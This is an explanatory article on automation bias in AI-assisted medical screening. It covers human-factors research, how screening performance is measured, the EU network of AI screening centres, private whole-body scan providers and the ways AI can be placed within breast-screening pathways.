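# AI-powered screening and diagnostic centres and the risk of automation bias

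## What is automation bias, and why is screening prone to it?

An AI-powered screening centre is a clinic, hospital department or screening unit that tests people without symptoms and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help judge the results. These results are most often images, such as mammograms (breast X-rays), retinal photographs or chest X-rays. A clinician usually remains responsible for the result, but how much of the reading they do varies.

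Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own observation. For example, a radiologist might pass a mammogram with a visible tumour because the software marked the image as normal, or call a healthy woman back because the software drew a box around a harmless shadow. Psychologists studied the bias in aircraft cockpits before medical researchers began studying it. It matters for screening because the clinician is often the main safeguard against the software's mistakes, and a clinician who tends to repeat those mistakes is a weaker safeguard.

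### How screening works and how programmes measure it

A doctor who examines a woman with a lump in her breast already has a reason to suspect disease, and can keep ordering tests until the lump is explained. A screening programme instead invites a whole age group, nearly all of it healthy. The reader (the clinician or AI system that judges whether an image is suspicious) has little to go on besides the image and perhaps an earlier one. A false alarm causes a healthy person anxiety and sometimes leads to a biopsy. If the reader misses a cancer, the woman has no symptom that would bring her back the following week.

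Prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease, is well under 1% in breast screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German programme, which found breast cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000. For North America, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives three or four per 1,000.

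Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test or reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test or reader clears. Recall means inviting a screened person back for more tests. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the disease.

Suppose a programme with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98.5% screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 (0.6%) have cancer.

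| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 45 | 149 | 194 |
| Not recalled | 15 | 9,791 | 9,806 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The programme finds 45 cancers, misses 15 and recalls about 149 healthy women. Its positive predictive value is 45 out of 194, or about 23%, so roughly three recalls in four are false alarms even though the specificity is close to perfect. The cause is the sheer number of healthy women. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 10% of patients had cancer, about 85% of the people flagged would have it. In general:

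positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when disease is this rare. The programme in the table is right 98.4% of the time, but someone who called every image normal would be right 99.4% of the time while missing every case.

These figures are close to those of a real programme. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that standard reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5% in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading. But recall practice varies between countries. The German programme recalled about 42 women per 1,000, around twice the rate in the example, and 14.9% of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

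A screening programme can estimate how many cancers it missed only later, by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In MASAI's standard arm, screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.76 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which gives a sensitivity of about 74%. This method is imperfect because some interval cancers grew so fast that no reader could have seen them on the earlier image, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that they are found only at the next screen.

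Most European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each image. In Germany, two radiologists read the mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference, and the programme recalls the woman only if the suspicion remains after discussion. About 12% of the examinations in the German study went to a conference and about 4% ended in recall. Other programmes leave the decision to a third reader or a panel, usually when the first two disagree. This final decision is generally called arbitration.

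### From the cockpit to the clinic

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens to people's attention when a computer monitors the instruments alongside them. *Automation bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, describes an experiment with airline pilots and attributes the errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut, in this case relying on the computer's output instead of checking the instruments.

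Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong output, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, described an experiment that measured both. In a simplified flight simulation, eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map and watched gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

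When the aid gave no prompt, the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 among students who had worked without an aid. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did. The students with the aid still did better overall, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. On average, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses across the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer across the 12 where it was wrong. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having, so a good average result does not rule the bias out.

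In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the operator is not necessarily at fault. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

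Automation bias became a concern in medicine as hospitals adopted decision support software, which offers clinicians alerts, diagnoses or recommendations. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers selected from 13,821 across several fields. In most of the research, people performed better overall with such systems, but Goddard and colleagues warned that researchers often overlooked the new errors the systems introduced. Their review also listed conditions that affect the bias, including workload, time constraint, task complexity, experience, and the user's trust and confidence.

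In screening, an omission error occurs when the reader overlooks a cancer because the AI did not mark it, and a commission error is typically a needless recall that follows a false mark. The two overlap when the software wrongly labels an image "normal" and the reader drops her own suspicion, because she has then both missed a cancer and acted on wrong advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

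### Complacency, anchoring, aversion and justified trust

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. It concerns where people direct their attention, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight they give the system's output when they decide. A radiologist who skims images tagged as normal is complacent. One who studies an image closely, sees a faint mass and dismisses it because the image is tagged as normal shows automation bias without complacency. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role.

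Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first estimate one encounters. The anchor can be a colleague's opinion or the doctor's own first impression. An AI score may also act as an anchor if it appears before the reader has looked at the image, leading the reader to adjust too little from it. Anchoring is therefore one way automation bias may arise.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's output even when it is correct. A possible case comes from emergency medicine. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. Even so, dispatchers who received its alerts seemed to neglect them, and did not identify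 significantly more arrests than those who received none. No study has established why. Hildt suggests a lack of trust, training or explanation, but also mentions that the tool gave relatively many false alerts. If that was the reason, some of the neglect may have been sensible.

Trusting an accurate tool is not a bias, because a tool that often detects what a reader misses provides good evidence. Sánchez distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one item of evidence and investigates any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to it. He presents these as the ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician.

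### When following a wrong output counts as bias

A reader who misses a cancer that the AI also missed has shown automation bias only if they would have found it without the AI's output. In the 10,000-women example, the readers miss 15 cancers without any AI. If an AI overlooks the same faint tumours that people overlook, both will often miss the same cancers even when the AI has not influenced the reader.

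Nobody can make the same decision afresh twice, so experiments compare groups of decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) is a clear example from outside screening. The researchers asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. The software sometimes gave correct alerts and sometimes missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. In the control condition it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking. Students could consult a drug reference throughout, and the researchers told them to rely on it if it conflicted with an alert.

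| | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed dangerous drugs in 77.8% of scenarios when the software failed, but they also missed almost half in the control condition, when they worked alone. The difference of about 29 percentage points points to automation bias. For false warnings the difference is about 57 points, because students working alone rarely left out a safe drug. These students used a simulated system, so the percentages do not carry over to radiologists, but the method of comparing results with a control condition does. If a study reports only how often clinicians agreed with a wrong AI, that figure includes errors they would have made anyway.

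A reader with AI may do worse than one without it on the few images the AI gets wrong, yet find more cancers over a year of screening, just as Skitka's students did better over 100 events. The bias is real in that situation, but removing the tool would be the wrong remedy.

### Why screening may invite the bias

Screening is hard even without AI because disease is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Besides the difference in prevalence,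 the laboratory readers knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have led to fewer misses there.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) draws on visual search research to offer two reasons why people miss rare targets: they stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before they report one. A "normal" label could plausibly add to both habits. Kunar's earlier experiments used computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Correct marks helped people find cancers, but misses rose sharply when the mark was in the wrong place or absent, which Kunar attributes to people coming to depend on the marks instead of their own judgement. When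 other researchers had people search for a letter T among Ls, a wrong mark did more harm if the target was rare. Kunar's participants were volunteers with no background in radiology, so the experiments are better evidence of a mechanism than of how specialists behave.

A second proposed cause is that the AI is usually right. In the German study, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal in the group where at least one radiologist used it, and the radiologists found cancer in only 20 of them, about one in 7,700. At 200 tagged examinations a week, a radiologist would see a known miss roughly once every nine months. The true number of misses will be higher, because the interval cancers were still to come. Each correct tag gives the reader good reason to trust the tags, but leaves them less prepared for an exception. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this automation bias may be useful,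 because readers who defer to the tags will recall fewer healthy women, but the same deference would also lead readers to miss the rare cancer wrongly tagged as normal.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. But people seem to follow a machine's errors even without exaggerated faith in it. Skitka's students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

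Screening makes it hard for radiologists to learn when to doubt the software, because they find out late or never about cancers that they and the software both missed. They learn of an unnecessary recall quickly, since further tests usually clear the woman within about two weeks, but a missed cancer stays unknown until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screen. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to judge the software's effect on interval cancers.

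Repetition and time pressure are the causes that authors name most often. Screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer, and many programmes are short of radiologists. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes automation bias as most dangerous where people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Experiments support this explanation less clearly. Lyell and colleagues gave every student some scenarios with an interruption and some with more complicated patients, and neither change affected the bias. The students showed the bias clearly while doing a single task, which is, in a sense, also the situation of a radiologist reading mammograms. This counts against what Lyell and colleagues describe as a prevailing view in human factors research, the study of how people work with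 machines, that the bias appears only when people do several tasks at once. It also suggests that a lighter workload alone may not remove the problem.

When a disease is rare, readers can also come to trust the software too little. If the figures in the 10,000-women example described an AI, about one in 650 of its "normal" labels would be wrong, as would about three in four of its alarms. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced them to designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the condition is. The same radiologist could therefore learn to accept "normal" labels too readily and to dismiss alarms too quickly, and either habit could lead to a missed cancer.

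## Where are AI screening centres opening, and who runs them?

An AI screening centre may be a public hospital that has added software to its scanners, a private clinic that sells whole-body scans to healthy customers, or a mobile unit that takes chest X-rays far from the nearest radiologist. Automation bias can occur only where a person sees the evidence and could decide differently. In the German breast screening programme, that person is a radiologist who reads the mammograms. Elsewhere, a clinician may see only the people the AI has flagged, in which case nobody can notice a case it missed.

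### The European network

On 3 October 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced "a European network of AI-powered advanced screening centres" in a speech at a technology conference in Turin. Lewin (2025), in *'I want Europe to be worthy of you'*, reported that she wanted the network to speed up the adoption of AI in healthcare and help doctors diagnose treatable diseases sooner. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces creation of future European medical network* (2025) reported that the details and funding were still unclear.

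The network became a flagship of the Apply AI Strategy, which the European Commission published the same month to promote the use of AI in industry and public services. According to the Commission's *AI for better health*, the network is meant to detect cancer and cardiovascular disease earlier, particularly in underserved areas.

The members of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres are existing hospitals and other healthcare organisations, although the name suggests a chain of new clinics and some coverage has described it that way. Key4biz's *Ue spinge sull'AI per diagnosi precoce cancro. Ma resta il nodo dati*, an Italian news report, stated that the Commission had already created about 270 centres, when that was the number of organisations that had signed up. The first call for members, the European Commission's *Join the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced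 Screening Centres* (2026), opened on 16 February 2026 to organisations that had deployed AI or were preparing to. Those not yet ready could join as observers if they committed to reaching a minimum standard by 2028, according to Digital Health Insights' *The EU begins recruiting hospitals for AI-powered screening centers* (2026). Members take part in joint studies of how AI tools perform in ordinary use. In return they get training, early access to research results and the title of EU reference site.

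Almost 270 organisations from the EU and neighbouring countries joined through that call. They met online on 11 May 2026 to discuss how to choose AI tools, fit them into clinical work and monitor them afterwards, with examples from stroke, melanoma, lung cancer and heart imaging. They also discussed whether a hospital should build or buy its software. The European Commission's *First meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026) calls the network a "community of practice", which describes it more accurately than its official name.

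A second call opened in May, and EIBIR, a European institute for biomedical imaging research, advertised it with a deadline of 10 September. When the network met again on 28 October, it had almost 350 members. The aim was to cover every EU member state by the end of 2029, but the European Commission's *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* reports that all were already represented. One hospital in a capital city would be enough to represent a country, even if it changed nothing for patients in the remote areas that the Commission wants to reach. Members will work in three groups, on cancer, on cardiovascular disease, and on regulation, governance, ethics and trust. Their next meeting is due in late January 2027.

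Members of the network share experience, but each hospital decides how its clinicians use the software and who checks the AI's output. One hospital might have two radiologists read every image, while another might use AI to decide which images a radiologist reads first. The network's joint work is mostly about checking whether a tool performs as well in a particular hospital as it did where its developers tested it.

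That kind of check is useful because most AI tools in use in the EU were trained on non-European data, according to Fulvia Raffaelli, who heads the digital health unit in the Commission's health department. Key4biz reported her example of skin cancer software that was trained on Asian populations and made more errors on European patients. A local test can reveal such a weakness before the tool reaches patients, but it cannot show whether the hospital's doctors will notice the remaining errors.

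### What the EU is paying for

The network has no dedicated budget line and draws on several EU programmes, including the Digital Europe Programme, which offered €9 million for two large pilots of AI in medical imaging. Each project receives €4.5 million and needs at least seven applicants from five countries, including an industrial partner, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Apply AI*. The call closed on 1 October 2026 with 19 proposals, and Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a page that tracks EU funding calls, lists February 2027 as the expected date for results. The pilots had therefore produced no evidence by the end of 2026.

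The European Commission's *Large-Scale Pilots of AI and GenAI for Medical Imaging* (2026) requires projects to demonstrate the role of clinicians in validating the AI's findings. The AI's task is to flag findings "for review by qualified medical professionals", which could mean that a radiologist reads every scan with the AI's marks on it or opens only the scans the AI has flagged. This difference greatly affects the risk of omission errors, because a radiologist who sees only flagged scans can reject false alarms but cannot find a tumour in a scan the AI did not flag. The call also aims to reduce pressure on radiology services, which gives hospitals a reason to have radiologists read only the flagged scans.

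COMPASS-AI, a separate four-year project that started in October 2025, will write guidelines for hospitals on deploying AI. EIBIR's *COMPASS-AI* lists 12 partners, led by Maastricht University, and about €4.05 million in EU funding. The project will also study what helps and hinders the use of AI in clinics, test the guidelines in four pilots, some of them in remote centres with few resources, and run AI courses for health professionals. The guidelines build on FUTURE-AI, an existing framework whose six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Over-reliance is not a separate principle, although usability and explainability are both relevant to it.

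COMPASS-AI and the imaging pilots together come to about €13 million, which is modest given the size of the network, at almost 350 organisations. National programmes are doing much of the testing themselves, for example in Britain's EDITH trial of AI in breast screening.

### Private whole-body scans

Private prevention centres sell packages of tests for many diseases to anyone who can pay, whereas a national programme invites people of a certain age for a test aimed at one disease. Demand for private screening is growing in several countries. ABC11's *Whole-body MRI screenings gain popularity despite concerns from medical experts* (2026) attributes the revival of elective scans in part to promotion on social media, and Hindustan Times' *People are lining up for full-body scans. But are they necessary?* (2026) reports that one provider, Neko Health, had opened its first clinic in the United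 States.

The Indian company CENT launched in March 2026. *Cent launches AI-led platform for early detection of cancer, heart risk* (Abrar, 2026) describes it as selling directly to consumers, ahead of the usual route through a doctor, with a chief radiologist leading the clinical team. A visit takes about two hours and includes a whole-body MRI scan, a low-dose CT scan of the heart, a bone density scan, an electrocardiogram and more than 100 blood and other biomarker tests. AI helps combine the results into a risk report, which a doctor then discusses with the customer. The company's new centre in Gurugram, near Delhi, has two MRI machines and can perform 2,000 scans a month.

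NURA, a chain of centres that the Japanese firm Fujifilm has opened in India, uses low-dose CT instead. ThePrint's *Fujifilm launches AI-powered health centre in Gurugram* gives a price of 18,000 rupees and a 120-minute wait for results. A low dose of radiation produces a poorer image, so one AI system sharpens the image and another searches it for tumours and measures things such as calcium and abdominal fat. This adds a risk that ordinary screening software does not have, because if the first system smoothed away a faint shadow, neither the second system nor a doctor who looked only at the sharpened image would find it.

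"AI-powered" can also refer to work that has little to do with diagnosis. At Prenuvo, an American company that sells whole-body MRI, AI shortens the scan by building a clear image from less data, measures organs and compares new scans with old ones. Its diagnostic software was still in research and pilot programmes, according to *What A Baseline Whole-Body Scan Actually Reveals About Your Health*, a mindbodygreen article produced in partnership with the company. A radiologist can defer too much to a measurement of brain volume, but that is a different problem from deferring to software that labels a whole scan normal.

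### What a finding is worth

These companies mostly offer counts as evidence. At its launch, CENT reported that 26% of its first 1,500 scans had shown something clinically meaningful and 4% something critical. By June it had completed more than 5,000 scans, and Indian Pharma Post's *CENT expands to Delhi-NCR with new clinical prevention centre in Gurugram* (2026) repeats the company's new figures of nearly 30% and 5%. In that announcement, CENT did not define "clinically significant" or report how many findings further tests had confirmed or how many customers had benefited from treatment.

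Without that information the percentages are hard to interpret, because a large package of tests will flag many people who are perfectly well. If a healthy person has *n* independent checks, each with the same specificity, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − specificityⁿ

If healthy people each took 20 independent tests with the 98.5% specificity of standard reading in the MASAI trial, 26% of them would get at least one false alarm. A centre could therefore report a figure like CENT's without having found any disease, although real tests are not fully independent and this does not show that CENT's findings were false alarms. Blood tests add more false alarms because laboratories commonly set a test's normal range to include 95% of healthy people. A healthy person who takes 100 such tests should expect about five abnormal results.

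Many findings are real but harmless. Doctors call an abnormality, such as a kidney cyst, an incidental finding if it turns up on a scan done for another reason. The distinction between incidental and intended findings almost disappears when a scan is meant to detect any abnormality. Andrew Lacy, a co-founder of Prenuvo, told mindbodygreen that the average scan produces nine findings and that he could not remember one with none. Someone then has to decide which findings need a further scan or a biopsy. AI could help with that decision, but it could also produce more findings to assess.

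Overdiagnosis, the detection of a genuine disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, is harder to recognise than a false alarm. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer under the microscope, so further tests confirm it and the patient usually has treatment. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, and the patients themselves tend to believe that the scan saved them. Researchers can only estimate their number by comparing large groups of people with and without screening over many years.

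Overdiagnosis also distorts the survival figures that companies use to promote screening. NURA's medical director told ThePrint that about 30% of cancer patients in India survive for five years, against 70% in Japan, and attributed the low Indian figure to a lack of screening. That may well explain some of the gap, but overdiagnosis can raise the survival rate without preventing any deaths. If 100 people have dangerous cancers and 30 of them live for five years, the survival rate is 30%. If screening finds another 100 people with harmless cancers, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 65% (130 out of 200), although the same 70 people have died.

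Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates without lengthening anyone's life. A man who will die of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if a scan finds the tumour when he is 63, but not if symptoms reveal it at 67. Because of this effect, called lead-time bias, screening trials compare deaths among everyone invited, including those who never had cancer, instead of survival among patients.

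Whole-body scanning lacks support of that kind. In 2023 the American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, said there was no documented evidence that total-body screening prolongs life, and warned that it would lead to unnecessary follow-up tests. Prenuvo has carried out more than 200,000 scans. Imaging Technology News' *New Research Network Helps Track Disease Patterns with Whole-Body MRI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company launched a research network to "build the evidence base" for preventive medicine. The research may turn out to support the scans, which Prenuvo was already selling when the network launched.

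Private centres employ clinicians, so a person checks at least the findings that they discuss with the customer. NURA's doctors do not treat the people they scan, so the medical director argues that they have nothing to gain from a positive result. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves follow-up to the customer's own doctor. It may also make errors harder to count. A breast screening programme can look for interval cancers in a cancer registry, whereas a private centre would have to trace customers who may never return. If it does not trace them, the doctors who relied on the AI will not find out what they and the AI missed.

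### Where AI stands in for a specialist

At the Shantilal Shanghvi Eye Institute in Mumbai, outreach workers photograph the retinas of people from nearby slums with a smartphone-based device. Within seconds, software from the Indian company Remidio checks the photograph for signs of glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The workers have less specialist training, so the AI's results determine who should see an ophthalmologist. CNA's *India turns to AI to improve healthcare access* puts the company's prices at about $3,700 for the device and $1,500 a year for unlimited scans. A team that screened 5,000 people in its first year would pay about a dollar per person, not counting wages. Patients also save time. One labourer recalled missing work to spend whole days at government hospitals.

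In this programme, the ophthalmologist sees only some of the patients. Suppose that 1,000 people have their eyes photographed, 100 of them have a disease, and the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. These figures are invented, not Remidio's.

| | Disease | No disease | Who examines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 90 | 90 | Ophthalmologist |
| Not referred | 10 | 810 | Nobody |

The ophthalmologist examines 180 people instead of 1,000 and can correct all 90 false alarms. The ten people whose disease the AI missed go home without seeing the ophthalmologist. The worker who took their photographs cannot read them, so it would be misleading to say that a human reviewed their results, or to call the misses automation bias, since nobody set aside their own reading of the image in favour of the AI's.

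Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems at the University of the Witwatersrand, writes on allAfrica that mobile clinics in South Africa also use AI to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis. One study in rural KwaZulu-Natal screened nearly 10,000 people. A much larger programme had covered more than 450,000 people with 33 mobile clinics, according to figures the Stop TB Partnership presented in December 2024. Mining communities in Zimbabwe use similar technology to look for silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust.

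In 2021 the World Health Organization conditionally recommended that tuberculosis screening programmes may use computer-aided detection software instead of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. The AI does not make the diagnosis at this step. Someone with a suspicious X-ray normally goes on to a laboratory test, often of sputum, which looks for the bacterium itself. This test provides an independent check on the AI's positive results without a radiologist, but, as in Mumbai, a person with a clear X-ray may have no further test.

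Where nobody on site can read the image, human review is still possible in other forms. A worker can notice that a photograph is blurred and retake it. They can also ask about symptoms, and refer a man who has been coughing for weeks even if the AI has cleared his X-ray. Automation bias can occur here if the worker trusts the AI's result over the man's symptoms and sends him home. A rule that anyone with certain symptoms gets a laboratory test would leave less room for this error than an instruction to use judgement.

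Specialists elsewhere can also read some of the images later. If they read only the images that the AI flagged, they will find its false alarms but not its misses. To find misses, they would also need to read images that it cleared, and in the example above, one in every 82 of these would be a missed case. Reading them is slow work for a programme that turned to AI because it had too few specialists, but a few hundred images might be enough to reveal a serious fault.

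Specialists can do the most useful checking before the programme begins. Naidoo recommends testing a tool on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, because a tool that detects a disease well in one population may miss more cases in another. The programme can then adjust the screening criteria, for example by lowering the score above which the AI flags an image, and test again. Naidoo is also concerned that rural patients often have incomplete records or none, so the data used to build and test these systems may under-represent the people who depend on them most.

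These programmes also need a different standard of comparison from a European breast clinic. A tool that misses one case in ten may be a step backwards where the alternative is two experienced radiologists, but where the alternative is no screening, it finds nine in ten cases that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. The benefit depends on whether those patients can get treatment.

### Why health systems are adopting AI

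Industrial policy explains part of Europe's interest. Von der Leyen announced the network in a speech about helping European technology companies grow, and the imaging pilots must use European algorithms. She returned to the subject on 30 November 2026, when she received recommendations on AI and competitiveness that named health as one of six priority sectors. Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026) reports her warning that people can correct an error on a screen, but not a wrong action that AI has triggered in a hospital.

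On the same occasion she said that early diagnosis can reduce deaths from breast cancer by 30–40%. Public programmes and private companies both give earlier detection most readily as their reason when addressing the public. Her figure is for the effect of early diagnosis, not of AI. Breast screening already finds many cancers early, so AI can add to that benefit only by finding dangerous cancers that the existing readers would have missed or found later.

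Staff shortages are the more practical reason. The Commission cites ageing populations, rising demand and a lack of health workers. 5C Network, which makes software for radiologists, says India has one radiologist for every 100,000 people. Its software drafts a report on each scan, which a radiologist reviews and signs. TrueCheck Diagnostics, a clinic in Mumbai, has used the software for more than a year and told CNA that it has improved productivity.

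A shortage of radiologists also makes careful review harder. Roopesh Deshmukh, TrueCheck's director and a consultant radiologist, checks every word of every draft before signing, because the AI "can be really perfect but at times it can go haywire". A radiologist who works this way saves the time of writing a report but still has to look at the scan. A clinic can save more time only if its radiologists look less closely or at fewer scans.

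## What can the AI be asked to do in a screening pathway?

The same software can advise a radiologist, replace one or determine which images a radiologist sees. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which assessed 17 ways of using one AI tool in a Scottish screening service. Most such arrangements combine a few basic roles for the AI, which differ in what the clinician knows when judging the image and in who could still notice an AI mistake.

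| Position of the AI | What the clinician sees, and when | Who can still catch an AI miss | Who can still catch an AI false alarm | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks during reading | The image and the AI's marks together | The same reader | The same reader | Omission |
| Check after the decision | The image first, then an alert if the AI flagged what the reader cleared | The reader, before any alert | The reader, on a second look | Commission |
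| Replacement of the second reader | The first reader sees only the image | The first reader | The experts who arbitrate | Omission |
| Triage to one or two readers | The AI's risk level, then the image | One reader, who may know that the risk level is low | Two readers, then arbitration | Omission |
| Extra reader after a negative human decision | Nothing from the AI until humans have cleared the image | Both readers, beforehand | The experts who review the flagged image | Commission |
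| Decision without a clinician | Only the patients the AI has flagged | Nobody | The specialist who receives the referral | Omission |

Missed disease is the greater danger wherever a "normal" result from the AI means that a human reading is skipped or done less carefully. If the AI can only flag images that a clinician has already cleared, the typical harm is an unnecessary recall, which further tests can correct.

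### Advice to the clinician who is reading

The most familiar use of AI is to mark suspicious areas while the clinician reads. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, published while the trial was under way. The clinician still has the whole image and can in principle catch any error. She can look at a false mark and decide that it is harmless, but if the software misses a tumour, she has no mark to direct her to it.

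The AI can also check a radiologist's decision after it is made. The German software studied by Eisemann and colleagues has a feature called the safety net, which shows an alert if a radiologist clears an examination that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to review the decision and accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists took these alerts seriously. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw, and spent a median of 99 seconds on a safety-net examination, compared with 30 seconds on one that the AI had left unclassified.

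These radiologists still had some information from the AI before they opened an examination. The worklist showed whether the software had tagged it "normal", as it did for more than half of all women. If there was no tag, they could infer that the software had not confidently cleared the image. A programme that wants an independent first reading has to hide such hints as well as the marks.

### Replacing the second reader

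In a programme with double reading, the AI can replace the second human reader. One human reads the mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI analyses it separately. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman receives a negative result. If their results differ, the case goes to arbitration.

The value of any second reader depends on how far the two readers miss the same cancers. If one reader misses a share *m*₁ of cancers and the other misses a share *m*₂, the share that both miss is:

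*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two readers' misses. Suppose there are 60 cancers and each reader misses 30% of them. The number missed by both will be about 5 if their misses are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), about 12 if *ρ* is 0.5, and 18 if they always miss the same ones (*ρ* = 1).

Automation bias raises *ρ*. A reader who knows that the AI cleared an image is more likely to miss what the AI missed, so two readings catch little more than one. Hiding the AI's result from the first reader prevents this, although the reader and the AI may both still miss the faintest tumours.

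Automation bias can return at arbitration if the experts know which result came from the AI. They might uphold the AI's false alarm, or dismiss a real cancer because the AI rated the image as normal. The second error is worse because the human reader had already found the cancer.

Programmes also have to decide when agreement between a human reader and the AI is final. De Vries and colleagues simulated two rules. Under "triage", the AI's result replaced the second reader's whenever it matched the first reader's, whether for or against recall. Under "triage negatives", it did so only when both cleared the case, so a second human still read every case the first reader wanted to recall. One version of "triage" reduced the workload by 44% but missed a cancer that routine reading had found, while one version of "triage negatives" reduced it by 37% and missed none.

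The threshold, the score above which the AI flags an image, also needs checking in each service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI in the British National Health Service (NHS), first simulated replacing the second reader with the AI on old mammograms. This cut reading time by 32% in the simulation. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. If the threshold is too high, the AI misses more cancers, and the first reader could not tell because they cannot see the AI's results.

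### Triage and the extra reader

In triage, the AI's score determines how many people read an image. The MASAI software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. This saves work because most women have low scores, and the images most likely to show cancer still get two readers.

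A cancer that the AI gives a low score is more likely to be missed because only one person reads the image, and that person may know about the low score. Suppose the AI gives low scores to 6 of the 60 cancers in the example. A reader who normally misses 30% of cancers would miss about two of the six. If the low scores made her less careful and she missed 60%, she would miss nearly four. If she always deferred to the AI, she would miss all six. The harm therefore depends on both how many cancers the AI scores too low and how much the reader trusts it.

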